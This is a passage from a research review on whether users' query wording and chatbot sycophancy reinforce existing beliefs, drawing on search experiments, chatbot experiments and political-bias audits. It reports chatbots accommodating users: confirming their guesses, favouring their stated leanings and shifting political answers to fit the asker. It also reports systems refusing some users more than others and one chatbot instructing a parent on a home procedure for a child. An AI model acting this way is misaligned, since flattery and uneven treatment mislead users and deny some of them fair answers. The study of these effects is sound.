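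Leung and Urminsky also looked at real searches from the weeks between the 2020 US presidential election and the inauguration. The higher the Republican share of the vote in a state, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" compared with the same phrases for Biden. The correlation was 0.53 across the 50 states and Washington, DC. It can't be compared with the correlations for individuals, because averaging over millions of people removes most of the personal variation that keeps those low. The state data also don't show who searched. A Biden voter in Alabama wondering why her neighbours thought Trump had won might have typed "Trump won" too.

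### Search engines and chatbots

People tend to type keywords into a search engine and full sentences into a chatbot, and a full sentence has more room for an opinion. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in a study of 115 people in the United States. Each participant looked into one of three disputed questions: whether the government should provide universal health care, whether cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement should get federal funding, or whether to eliminate student debt. Participants first rated their opinion on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side.

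The researchers then randomly assigned each person a search engine, a chatbot, or a chatbot that cited its sources. Participants had to enter at least three queries and then write an essay of 50 to 100 words.

All three systems searched the same set of documents rather than the open web. For each topic, the researchers collected 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 were against and 9 were neutral. The search engine listed titles with the first 200 characters of each document. The chatbots used GPT-4 to write a reply from the passages they retrieved, with instructions to stay neutral. Sharing the documents rules out the possibility that one group typed more slanted queries because its system had more slanted material. However, the search engine was much simpler than Google, and people may adapt their queries to what a system handles well.

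Two researchers, who didn't know which system each person had used, both sorted a fifth of the 391 queries into four categories: consistent with the person's opinion, inconsistent with it, neutral, or not a query. For example, "What are the benefits of giving federal funding to sanctuary cities?" is consistent for someone who supports the funding. The two agreed on nearly all the queries (a kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 perfect agreement), and one of them classified the rest. Each person's score was the percentage of consistent queries minus the percentage of inconsistent ones. The essays were scored in a similar way, sentence by sentence.

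| Excess of belief-consistent material | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Sentences in the essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |

Chatbot users entered about three and a half queries each, so a 15 per cent excess of belief-consistent over inconsistent queries means roughly one extra consistent query for every two people. Sharma and colleagues also report averages of 20 per cent consistent and 5 per cent inconsistent queries, apparently for all participants. The difference equals the 15.0 in the table for the chatbot without sources, so these averages may describe only that group. If so, the coders saw no lean in about three quarters of the group's queries.

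The essays are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral systems gave people fairly balanced information despite their queries. Alternatively, people may have just written down what they already thought, since a 50-word essay takes little research.

A third possibility is that people using the search engine were just as selective, but in choosing which results to open. They could type a neutral query such as "sanctuary cities funding" and then open only the articles that appealed to them. The query score doesn't count clicks, and much of the partisan gap in Robertson and colleagues' Google records appeared in clicks. A chatbot user who wants to hear from one side has to express that preference in the question.

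One result suggests that chatting made some difference beyond the queries. After the search, everyone rated two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, people who had used the search engine agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the other one. For the two chatbot groups, the gaps were 1.8 and 1.9 points. But opinions on the topic itself hardly moved in any group. The evidence is also weak, because each chatbot group had fewer than 40 people and nobody rated such articles before the search.

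### Asking ChatGPT about politics

The preprint *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports weaker effects in the questions people ask ChatGPT about politics. Its first study examined prompts from two groups, of 508 and 533 people, and found limited evidence that people sought out their own side's views and no evidence that they avoided the other side's.

In another of its studies, 495 people saw previews of ChatGPT's arguments and chose among them, and this time they favoured their own side. In a separate experiment, 970 people saw ChatGPT replies that agreed with their views, disagreed with them or were balanced. People found the disagreeing replies the least credible, and those replies made them seek more information that supported their own views.

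This may conflict less with Sharma and colleagues than it seems to. Their main finding comes from comparing chatbots with a search engine, which the preprint does not do. If three quarters of chatbot queries have no lean, another team could reasonably conclude that the same queries give limited evidence of selective exposure.

If there is a real difference, the task is a likely cause. Sharma and colleagues asked for an essay, which gives people a reason to collect arguments for a position. They also required at least three queries, so people wrote most of their queries after reading a reply. Even a neutral reply contains things a person with a firm opinion disagrees with. The preprint's experiment suggests that people look for support after reading something they disagree with, which would make later queries more one-sided than first ones. Scoring each person's first query separately would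 be a simple way to check.

The preprint's own results also suggest that the bias depends on the task. Its studies all used the same chatbot and general subject, but people showed a clearer bias when they picked from arguments in front of them than when they wrote prompts. We would expect this difference if seeing a list of options makes it easier to choose a side.

The topic could also matter. Leung and Urminsky found nearly four times as many directional terms for coronavirus as for crime, using the same method for both. But the preprint and Sharma and colleagues' experiment both covered immigration, so their topics partly overlapped.

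Coding is the hardest explanation to rule out. An opponent of universal health care might ask "Would universal health care raise taxes?" to find arguments against it, and a supporter might ask because she is worried about the answer. One team could code the question as leaning against universal health care, and another could code it as neutral because it asks about a fact. A kappa of 0.91 means that two people applied the same rule consistently, but another team might have chosen a different rule. With only three or four queries per person, a few such decisions could change the scores noticeably. Running one coding scheme over both sets of prompts would show how much of the difference is due to coding.

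### Questions from everyday use

In all of these experiments, the participants looked something up because they were told to. Records of ordinary conversations avoid this problem. *What's Up, Doc?* analyses 11,000 health conversations from two large public collections of chatbot logs. The researchers used a language model to identify leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work, among messages that asked for treatment recommendations. A human check of 100 messages found 88 per cent of the model's labels correct.

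About 23 per cent of the treatment messages contained a leading question, as did about a third of the conversations in which someone asked about treatment. Users often asked these leading questions after an earlier question about treatment, so counting only opening messages would miss many of them.

Two clinicians then read 75 of the leading questions to see how many asked about an inappropriate treatment. One flagged 26 and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18, or 24 per cent of the sample. Combined with the rate of leading questions, this suggests that around one treatment message in 18 asks a leading question about something both clinicians would advise against. Some people asked what dose to take of a herb or supplement that is not a standard treatment. In the most worrying case, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on a child at home. The chatbot warned that only professionals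 should do it, but still answered the question literally and gave instructions.

The figure of 23 per cent is close to the share of directional terms for caffeine, but the two measure different things. A user who asks "Will this drug work for my migraines?" names a treatment without revealing whether she believes in it. Her doctor may have just prescribed it, or she may suspect that it is useless. The chatbot can also answer no to this question.

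Political questions look more neutral. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study for Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, surveyed 2,009 people who use chatbots at least occasionally. During the online survey, they talked to a chatbot, first asking about any political topic on their minds. They then read a short news headline on a topic that interested them but that they knew little about, and asked the chatbot about that topic.

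Most opening prompts were plain questions, and many of the rest were keywords such as "Iran war". The wording was emotionally neutral in 69 per cent of prompts on people's own topics and 76 per cent on the assigned ones. Factual questions made up 81 and 69 per cent, respectively. People rarely opened with only a statement, such as "a real-name requirement is bad". The study's categories for such prompts add up to about 2 per cent on people's own topics and 5 per cent on the assigned ones, and not all of these statements were opinions. In later messages, people seldom told the chatbot that it was right or wrong.

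So explicit belief cues seem to be rare when people start a political conversation. The study shows less about directional wording, because it measured emotional tone by looking up words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. "Iran war" would count as negative although it favours no side, while "Why does Germany need stricter borders?" could pass as neutral although it assumes that stricter borders are needed. The researchers also expect people's existing opinions to shape their prompts more in real life than in a survey. This difference seems especially likely for the second task, which deliberately gave people an unfamiliar subject.

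Stefan Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found something similar for ordinary prompts during Norway's 2025 election campaign. He compared how chatbots, search engines and news sites distributed their emphasis among issues, candidates and parties. For ordinary prompts, the chatbots gave issues and candidates much the same emphasis as search engines and news sites did, though they treated the major parties more equally than the news sites did. When a prompt included personal details such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots emphasised different issues and parties.

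Geiß also ran a small survey of voters. Few of them used chatbots for the election, and those who did mostly asked conventional questions. He concluded that chatbots currently had little impact, but warned that users and chatbots could together start a spiral of partisan selection. The low impact depends on habits that might change. Unconventional queries would become normal if people got used to telling chatbots about themselves. The same would happen if chatbots remembered what users had told them before, even if users didn't change how they asked.

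### When the user's belief is unknown

Neither the health logs nor the German prompts include what each user believed about the matter, so nobody can tell whether a directional query leans towards that belief or away from it.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 questions about coffee: 150 about benefits, 100 about risks and 750 neutral. If coffee lovers asked about the benefits and sceptics asked about the risks, all 250 directional questions are belief-consistent, and the excess is 25 per cent. If the sceptics asked about the benefits and the coffee lovers about the risks, the excess is minus 25 per cent. The log is the same in both cases, so a larger one would measure the share of each kind of question more precisely but wouldn't show which case is true.

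Inferring people's beliefs from their questions assumes what the researcher wants to find out. If people who ask about the benefits of coffee are presumed to probably like it, every directional query is consistent with the asker's belief by definition. Earlier messages are a better source, since someone may have mentioned that she drinks five cups a day and feels great. However, using them restricts the analysis to people who talk about themselves, who may also ask different questions.

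Logs also miss the selective exposure that occurs when people don't ask a question at all. Someone who is certain that coffee is harmless, for example, may never look it up. This may be the strongest form of selective exposure.

The obvious solution is to ask people what they believe and then record what they type. Leung and Urminsky did this, as did Sharma and colleagues, but both teams asked about beliefs just before the search. Stating an opinion on nuclear energy, for example, may make people more likely to express it in the next thing they write, or more careful to look balanced. A researcher could reduce both effects by asking chatbot users about their beliefs on many subjects, waiting a few weeks, and then, with their permission, collecting the questions they had asked in the meantime.

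## Experiments with people that assign the query or the answer

People who look up the benefits of caffeine may think well of it afterwards only because they already did. An experimenter can rule this out by randomly assigning each person one of two queries. With enough people, the two groups start with about the same mix of beliefs about caffeine, so those beliefs can't explain a difference between the groups afterwards.

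An experimenter can also assign the answer, for instance by secretly showing people the results of a different query or telling a chatbot how to choose its evidence. Both kinds of experiment measure what people believe or do afterwards, which the wording of an answer alone can't show.

### Opposite searches on Google

In Studies 2a to 2f, Leung and Urminsky had 1,658 people search Google on one of the six topics from their survey of search terms. Each person got one of two opposite terms at random, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". They ran the search, posted a screenshot of the results and rated their opinion. On all six topics, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their assigned terms.

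The table gives each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. The last column is from Study 3, described below, which used ChatGPT instead of Google.

| Topic | Google (*d*) | ChatGPT (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
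| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin and society | 0.69 | not tested |

Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person from each group at random. The person who searched "nuclear energy is good" will have the higher opinion of nuclear energy about 84 per cent of the time. The person who searched for rising crime rates will expect more crime about 58 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

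These gaps are between two opposite queries, so they are larger than the effect of a directional query compared with a neutral one. The caffeine study included a third group with a balanced search term. On a seven-point scale, beliefs averaged 5.06 after searching for benefits, 4.43 after the balanced search and 3.51 after searching for risks. Compared with the balanced search, searching for benefits raised beliefs by 0.63 points and searching for risks lowered them by 0.92.

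The effect on the average searcher is much smaller, because in the survey, caffeine search terms that matched the person's belief outnumbered opposing ones by only about 7 in every 100. If each directional term shifts beliefs by about 0.8 points, people's own wording moves them about 0.05 points towards their existing view on average.

Most of the search terms in the survey didn't lean either way, but Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* reported that 90 per cent of people unknowingly phrase searches to reinforce their beliefs. That figure may come from a question about motives. In the studies that asked it, between 5 and 11 per cent of people said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, so around 90 per cent said they hadn't.

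People told to search for "caffeine health benefits" might also guess what the experimenter hopes to find, or start thinking about benefits. To check this, Leung and Urminsky gave 251 other people one of the three caffeine terms but showed everyone the same Google results, from the balanced search. The three groups' beliefs did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.52). With about 84 people per group, this test would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as 1.08, though it could have missed one of 0.2 or 0.3. The slant in the results therefore caused most or all of the effect.

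### Results for a query nobody typed

As in Study 1b, people in Study 2g chose their own food or drink and wrote a search term for it. They then used what they thought was a test version of a new search engine. Whatever their wording, it showed the top ten Google results for the food's name followed by either "health benefits" or "health risks", chosen at random. Among the 674 people in the final sample, those who saw the results on benefits rated their food 4.30 on average, and those who saw the results on risks rated theirs 3.62.

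Leung and Urminsky report an effect size of *d* = 1.97 for this gap, but their other figures imply about 0.35. For two groups of similar size, *d* is about 2*t*/√*N*, and here *t* = 4.51 and *N* = 674. They probably printed the standard deviation instead, since dividing the gap of 0.68 points by 0.35 gives a standard deviation of about 1.96. They seem to have done the same when they repeated the analysis without people who wanted to confirm a belief. They report 1.93, but *t* = 4.23 with 603 people implies 0.34.

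The corrected effect is about a third the size of the effect for caffeine on Google. This is probably partly because people chose different foods. Opinions of kale and cola together vary more than opinions of caffeine alone, which makes *d* smaller. But the gap in points was also smaller, at 0.68 compared with 1.55.

The engine ignored what people typed, so their wording can't explain the difference in beliefs. The slanted results were enough to produce it, even on a subject people had picked themselves. People also didn't seem to notice anything wrong, since both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant.

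Study 3 extended the test to chatbots. In it, 774 people each read ChatGPT 3.5's reply to one of eight queries, two opposing ones on each of four topics. The replies mentioned the other side. For example, the one on caffeine's benefits warned that too much could cause insomnia and nervousness. People's beliefs still differed depending on which query the reply answered, by about half a standard deviation on three of the topics.

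The effect size reported for caffeine, *d* = 0.1, is inconsistent with the accompanying *p* < 0.001. With about 194 readers per topic, a *d* of 0.1 gives *t* = 0.7 and a *p* of about 0.5, and *p* < 0.001 requires a *d* of at least 0.48. Leung and Urminsky report significant differences on all four topics, so the *d* is more likely to be the misprint.

Some of the queries in Study 3 may also have acted as belief cues. "Nuclear energy is good" reads like an opinion when typed to a chatbot and more like a search term when typed into Google, so ChatGPT may have been responding partly to the user's apparent view.

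Leung and Urminsky repeated the caffeine comparison with 296 people using Bing's AI search, which ran on GPT-4, and found the effect again. Bing rewrote some queries before answering them, such as changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did so inconsistently.

Study 5 tested whether a search could affect behaviour as well as belief. In it, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, summarised what they found and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had looked up benefits, 52 per cent took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 per cent of those who had looked up risks. That is a large difference for a single search, although the students chose soon after writing down the one-sided information they had found.

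### How much of a belief's persistence comes from wording

To find out how much people's own search wording keeps their beliefs in place, Leung and Urminsky compared it with wording that didn't depend on belief. In Study 4, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a Google search term. A randomly chosen half then used their own term, and the others used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Afterwards everyone rated their beliefs again.

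The resulting slope, *b*, shows how far apart two people's later beliefs tend to be for each point of difference between their earlier ones. It was 0.64 for people who used their own search terms and 0.55 for those who used the balanced term. Two people who started 3 points apart would end up about 1.9 points apart after searching with their own terms and 1.65 points apart after searching with the balanced term.

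Leung and Urminsky also report an interaction of −0.14, which is their estimate of how much the balanced search reduced the slope. A third figure, 0.045, is the part of the slope that runs from earlier belief through the rated direction of the search term to later belief. They don't convert any of these into a share of the total, but dividing each by 0.64 gives a rough one:

| Figure used for the contribution of wording | Size | Share of 0.64 |
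|---|---|---|
| Path through the search term's rated direction | 0.045 | 7% |
| Difference between the two slopes | 0.09 | 14% |
| Reported interaction | 0.14 | 22% |

The last two rows should be equal because both compare the same two slopes. They probably differ because the separate regression for each group included an extra predictor. A regression's degrees of freedom are the number of people minus the number of quantities it estimates. Fitting a simple line to each group means estimating four quantities in total, which leaves 747 degrees of freedom for 751 people, as reported for the interaction. The separate regressions have 366 and 379, or 745 together, which is consistent with one extra predictor in each.

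If the extra predictor was the direction of the search term, the slope of 0.64 leaves out the effect that passes through wording, and the full slope is 0.64 + 0.045 = 0.685. The difference from 0.55 would be 0.135, almost exactly the reported interaction. The shares in the first and last rows would become 7 and 20 per cent, so the range would barely change.

The low estimate may be too low because it depends on a single seven-point rating of each search term, which is a crude guide to the pages that Google will return. The high estimate may be too high because people given the balanced term were explicitly searching for both sides, so they probably saw a broader set of results than an ordinary neutral search would have returned. The high estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.27, or 2 to 41 per cent of the slope.

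Most of the remaining 78 to 93 per cent is the slope of 0.55 that was left when everyone used the same query. It can't be called the model's share, because the study used Google and there was no chatbot to respond to what people believed. Some of the remainder may come from selective reading, or from people wanting their second rating to be consistent with their first. Much of it may be sensible, since someone who has read a lot about caffeine shouldn't abandon her view after one page of search results.

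The 7 to 22 per cent doesn't belong entirely to the user, either, since it also depended on Google answering literally.

### A chatbot that chooses the evidence

Batista and Griffiths kept the user's task the same and varied how the chatbot chose its evidence. They adapted Wason's number task for 557 people and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. Everyone started with the triple 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another triple that fitted the true rule, that all three numbers must be even. They guessed again, saw one more triple and made a final guess.

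According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt, though 21 eventually did. Batista and Griffiths' participants, unlike Wason's, couldn't propose triples, so the positive test strategy can't explain which evidence they saw. They could influence that evidence only through the guess they told the chatbot.

Each person got one of five versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their hidden instructions:

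| Version | How it chose triples | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random Sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Rule Disconfirming | To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about triples, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Rule Confirming | To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT | No special instructions | 5.9% |

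People who talked to the default chatbot were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as people who saw random triples, and they became 5.4 points more confident on average. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming version and fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming version and 56.8 with random triples.

The random triples may have worked better than the disconfirming ones because they ruled out more guesses at once. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two". The disconfirming chatbot might show 2-8-14, which refutes that guess but still fits "even numbers in equal steps". A random triple such as 14-4-10 refutes both guesses.

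Batista and Griffiths concluded that the default chatbot behaved like the one they had told to confirm people's guesses. The evidence is good for confidence, where these two versions differed by about 4 points and the disconfirming version was 26 points below the default. It is weaker for finding the rule. The researchers counted two versions as equivalent if their success rates were within 11.9 percentage points of each other, a generous margin when the rates were only 5.9 and 8.4 per cent. Even the confirming and disconfirming versions were only 5.7 points apart, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

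Dropout was also uneven, with about 16 per cent of the people who saw random triples giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent in the confirming group. But even if none of the missing people had changed their confidence, the average fall with random triples would still have been about 48 points.

### Why confirming examples are so convincing

Batista and Griffiths expected this pattern from their argument about the ideal reasoner, who mistakes selected evidence for a random sample. In the number game, a single example can badly mislead someone who makes that mistake. If the task only uses numbers up to 20, there are 1,000 possible triples of even numbers, but only 8 that go up by two. If the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and the chatbot picks a fitting triple at random, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 is 1 in 8. If the rule is just "even numbers", the chance is 1 in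 1,000. Seeing 8-10-12 therefore multiplies the odds of "going up by two" over "even numbers" by 125 for a person who believes the triples are random, even if the chatbot picked it to fit her guess.

They also prove a result about groups. Let *p(h|d₀)* be the probability that a person gives to hypothesis *h* after seeing the first triple, *d₀*. She picks a guess *h\** according to these probabilities, and the chatbot then picks a new triple, *d₁*, from those that fit the guess. Averaged over all the guesses and triples that might come up,

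E[*p(h|d₀, d₁)*] = *p(h|d₀)*.

The average belief is the same after the chatbot's example as before it. People make each guess as often as they believe it, so the chatbot's examples turn up exactly as often as people would expect from their beliefs, and evidence that matches expectations can't shift the average. If 90 per cent of people favour "going up by two" and 10 per cent favour "even numbers", the chatbot doesn't, on average, help the group discover that the 10 per cent are right. But someone who keeps telling it the same guess becomes more and more certain of that guess.

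The experiment fits this argument but doesn't show why the default model chose its examples. The guess is a belief cue, so choosing triples to fit it is a form of accommodation. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on human ratings may have led the model to agree. They also suggest that the model may have treated a guess as a request to check it, which would be closer to literal answering.

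### Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot

All of Batista and Griffiths' participants used some version of the chatbot, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have done better without one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison with 1,510 people and 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much to give a stranger. For each task, people said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The suggested opening message included the person's leaning.

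The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, favoured the user's leaning. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported that side. Yet talking to it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and talking to one reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 experts, 82 per cent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

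Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident about their leaning. It took the user's side in 77 per cent of the considerations it raised, and people who talked to it ended up about as far apart as those who had no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the benefit people got from the ordinary chatbot.

This can be reconciled with Batista and Griffiths, because a chatbot can be better than nothing and still worse than a neutral source. Increasing the supportive share from 62 to 77 per cent reduced convergence by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, a chatbot that supported each side equally would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations rather than 0.22. Nobody tested such a chatbot, so this is only a rough guess.

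The tasks also differed in what the chatbot could provide. In the number game, it could only give examples, and well-chosen examples gave a person no reason to doubt her guess. In a tax problem, it could explain the calculation. People who used the ordinary chatbot improved by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. They may also have discounted the chatbot's support because they expected it to support them. The user in the basic version of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* can't discount its support, because she assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Conlon and Schwardmann's results provide some evidence of discounting, since the chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly.

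### Agreeable arguments and an agreeable tone

A chatbot's arguments seem to matter more than how warmly it treats the user. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. In the number game, the version that praised people's thinking did no worse than the default.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The AI's Poker Face*, a study of 616 people in Britain. Most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the chatbot to hold either view or no particular view, regardless of what the user thought. A control group only recorded their own opinions. People moved toward the view the chatbot was assigned, and they moved further when that view was pro-feminist. The chatbot without an assigned view also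 made people more pro-feminist.

A push like that towards one side confirms the views only of users who were already on that side. Frantzi and colleagues also found no link between changes of opinion and the chatbot's sycophancy, which included validating users and softening disagreement. However, they judged nearly every conversation to be sycophantic, so they had few non-sycophantic ones for comparison.

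A smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), assigned each person a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or was balanced. Of the people who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 33 per cent for the reinforcing one and 31 per cent for the balanced one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The experiment had just 83 people across the three groups, so the similar results for the reinforcing and balanced chatbots don't show that reinforcement is harmless.

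### Short sessions, mild topics and older models

These experiments were brief. The median participant finished Batista and Griffiths' study in 5.4 minutes, and Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations lasted about three minutes. Leung and Urminsky measured beliefs in the same session as the search. An effect might fade within a day, or grow if the person keeps asking similar questions.

People can also change their minds fairly easily about most of Leung and Urminsky's topics. They chose caffeine for several studies partly because its benefits and risks both seem plausible. They expect broader information to help less when people have strong views. People care even less about the number game.

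One-sided searching may also do less harm when most of the available information supports the same conclusion. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, researchers assigned people different goals for an online search on a subject affected by misinformation. Misbelief fell on average whatever the goal. It fell most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to confirm what they thought. This doesn't contradict the narrow search effect, because the experiment assigned a goal rather than a query. A person who wants to confirm a false claim may still find mostly pages that debunk it.

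The technology has also changed since Leung and Urminsky's studies. Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries in ordinary search results (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025), so repeating the Google studies today might also test a chatbot's answer. No one seems to have published a direct repetition of Study 3 with a model from 2025 or 2026.

The closest evidence on current models comes from a check that Conlon and Schwardmann ran on 102 other models, including several released in 2026. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But the messages explicitly stated that leaning, so the check doesn't show whether a current model would answer "caffeine health benefits" as literally as ChatGPT 3.5 did, or how much its answer would change a reader's mind.

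## Audits that keep the question fixed and change what the model knows about the user

Researchers can measure accommodation without recruiting participants. They use a script to ask a chatbot the same question many times, changing only the accompanying information about the user.

### Running an audit

With memory switched off, the auditor opens a new conversation and asks, "What are the health effects of coffee?" In another new conversation, she types "I'm sure coffee is good for me" and then the same question. A person or a second language model scores each reply without seeing which prompt produced it, perhaps by the percentage of its points that favour coffee. The cue effect is the average score when the prompt includes the user's belief minus the average score when it doesn't.

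An audit needs many runs of both prompts. Suppose scores for the same prompt vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two single replies then has a standard deviation of about 14, so a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. With 50 replies to each prompt, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 2 points, so a gap of 8 is unlikely to be chance.

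Even a reliable difference may have nothing to do with the user's belief, since the cue also makes the prompt longer and more personal. The auditor can check this with an uninformative preamble, such as "I'm writing this in my kitchen." She should also try the opposite cue, "I'm sure coffee is bad for me." If both cues make the replies more favourable to coffee, the model isn't following the user's belief. She also has to count refusals, because an average of the answers won't show that a model answers coffee lovers but declines to answer sceptics.

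Some earlier work only counted how often chatbots agreed. In 2024, Jan Nehring and colleagues gave opinionated statements to five chatbots and found that all of them tended to agree. But a chatbot may agree with a statement it would have endorsed anyway. To isolate accommodation, researchers also need the chatbot's answer when the user gives no opinion.

### Telling six models the asker's politics

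Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used most of these controls on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Their main test used the 500 multiple-choice questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, out of about 1,500 from Pew Research Center surveys. Each model received each question either alone or after a preamble such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They then calculated whether its answer was closer to those of Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning Americans.

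| Preamble | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no preamble |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The researcher preamble made little difference, so the models weren't reacting to just any introduction. The conservative preamble put all six models on the Republican side for most questions.

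The size of the progressive effect depends on the measure. In percentages of questions, the progressive preamble shifted models by 10 to 17 points and the conservative one by 28 to 62, about three or four times as much. Törnberg and Schimmel's headline figure, a conservative effect eight times as large, is based on the Wasserstein distance. This measures how much of one set of answers would have to move along the response scale, and how far, to match another set. On this measure, the progressive preamble brought answers closer to Democrats by 0.010 on average, while the conservative one brought them closer to Republicans by 0.081.

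The percentages can change a good deal while the distance hardly does, because a small shift can move a question across the dividing line if it was already close. The ratio of eight is also unstable. When the researchers averaged four runs instead of using one, the progressive effect on the distance from Democrats fell from 0.010 to zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. It is much more certain that the conservative effect is larger, since it was larger in all six models (*p* = 0.031, the lowest value their two-sided test can produce with six models). The conservative effect was also large compared with the variation between runs of the same prompt.

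The models did the same on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. All six scored left of centre without a preamble, and the conservative preamble moved five of them to the right of centre. Agreement counts as right-wing for 36 of the quiz's statements and as left-wing for 20. A model that tends to agree with everything would therefore look more conservative than it is, much as the agreeable interviewees in Zuckerman and colleagues' study seemed to have whatever trait they were asked about.

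This audit excluded the 5.5 per cent of responses that the researchers couldn't match to one of the options, so a model that refused to answer mainly for one kind of user would look more even-handed than it was.

### How neutral is a question with no preamble?

One explanation for the asymmetry is that the models already answered most questions much as Democrats did, so a progressive asker could hardly move them further. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another possibility, that the question alone already implies an asker who wants a Democratic answer. A progressive preamble would then add little information.

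To test this, they took the 30 most partisan questions and had each model guess which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time when the question had no preamble, 87 per cent when the asker was progressive and 19 per cent when the asker was conservative. When the models described the likely asker of the bare question, 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar, often because of the multiple-choice format.

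This is suggestive, but a model might also assume that the asker wants whichever answer the model considers correct. The models didn't rate the asker as particularly left-wing either, with an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

The researcher preamble mostly repeats what the models had already guessed, so it doesn't settle how much that guess affects their answers. Three other preambles are more useful. They describe the asker as a student doing homework, a retiree or "an ordinary American answering a survey". On the 30 questions, these changed the distance from Democrats by −0.008, 0.032 and 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican preamble. Most of the left lean therefore remains when the asker is an ordinary person, so guessing that a researcher is asking probably explains only a small part of it.

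Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the further left a model leaned without a preamble, the further right it moved when the preamble presented the user as conservative (a correlation of 0.80). They see this as a sign of accommodation, since they would expect a model with firm left-wing views to move less. With six models, this correlation falls just short of statistical significance. It would also arise if the conservative preamble brought every model to roughly the same position, because models that started further left would move further.

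The answer without a cue is a sound baseline for measuring the cue effect, but it may already agree with one group of users. A progressive will get answers that match her views on most of these questions without revealing her politics, while a conservative gets them mainly by revealing his. Even with the cues, answers matched the asker's side on 85 to 93 per cent of questions for progressives and roughly 57 to 86 per cent for conservatives, so if we measured only the cue effect, we would wrongly conclude that conservatives hear more agreement.

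### Counting who gets an answer

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counted refusals as a result. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six newer systems, 50 for each combination of system, topic and user. In most, the user revealed a view over several messages, asked a fixed question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In the baseline conversations, the user revealed nothing before asking.

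Two language models sorted the replies and scored their positions from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal). A reply that set out both sides without taking one counted as a refusal. Studies often score such replies as 5, but then a system that refuses everyone can have the same average as one whose answers score 10 for liberals and 0 for conservatives.

On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused only 7 per cent of the time. Its average position was 4.8 for strongly conservative users, 6.8 for users who revealed nothing, and 8.4 for the most liberal users. The shifts in the two directions were therefore about equal, unlike those Törnberg and Schimmel found. A baseline of 6.8 leaves room to move in both directions, so this result fits the idea that their models had little room to move left.

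The other systems refused at least three quarters of the time. Gemma, an open model from Google, refused every abortion question. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Some of those conservatives were given a liberal position and others a conservative one, so the main difference between them and other users was how often Claude took a position.

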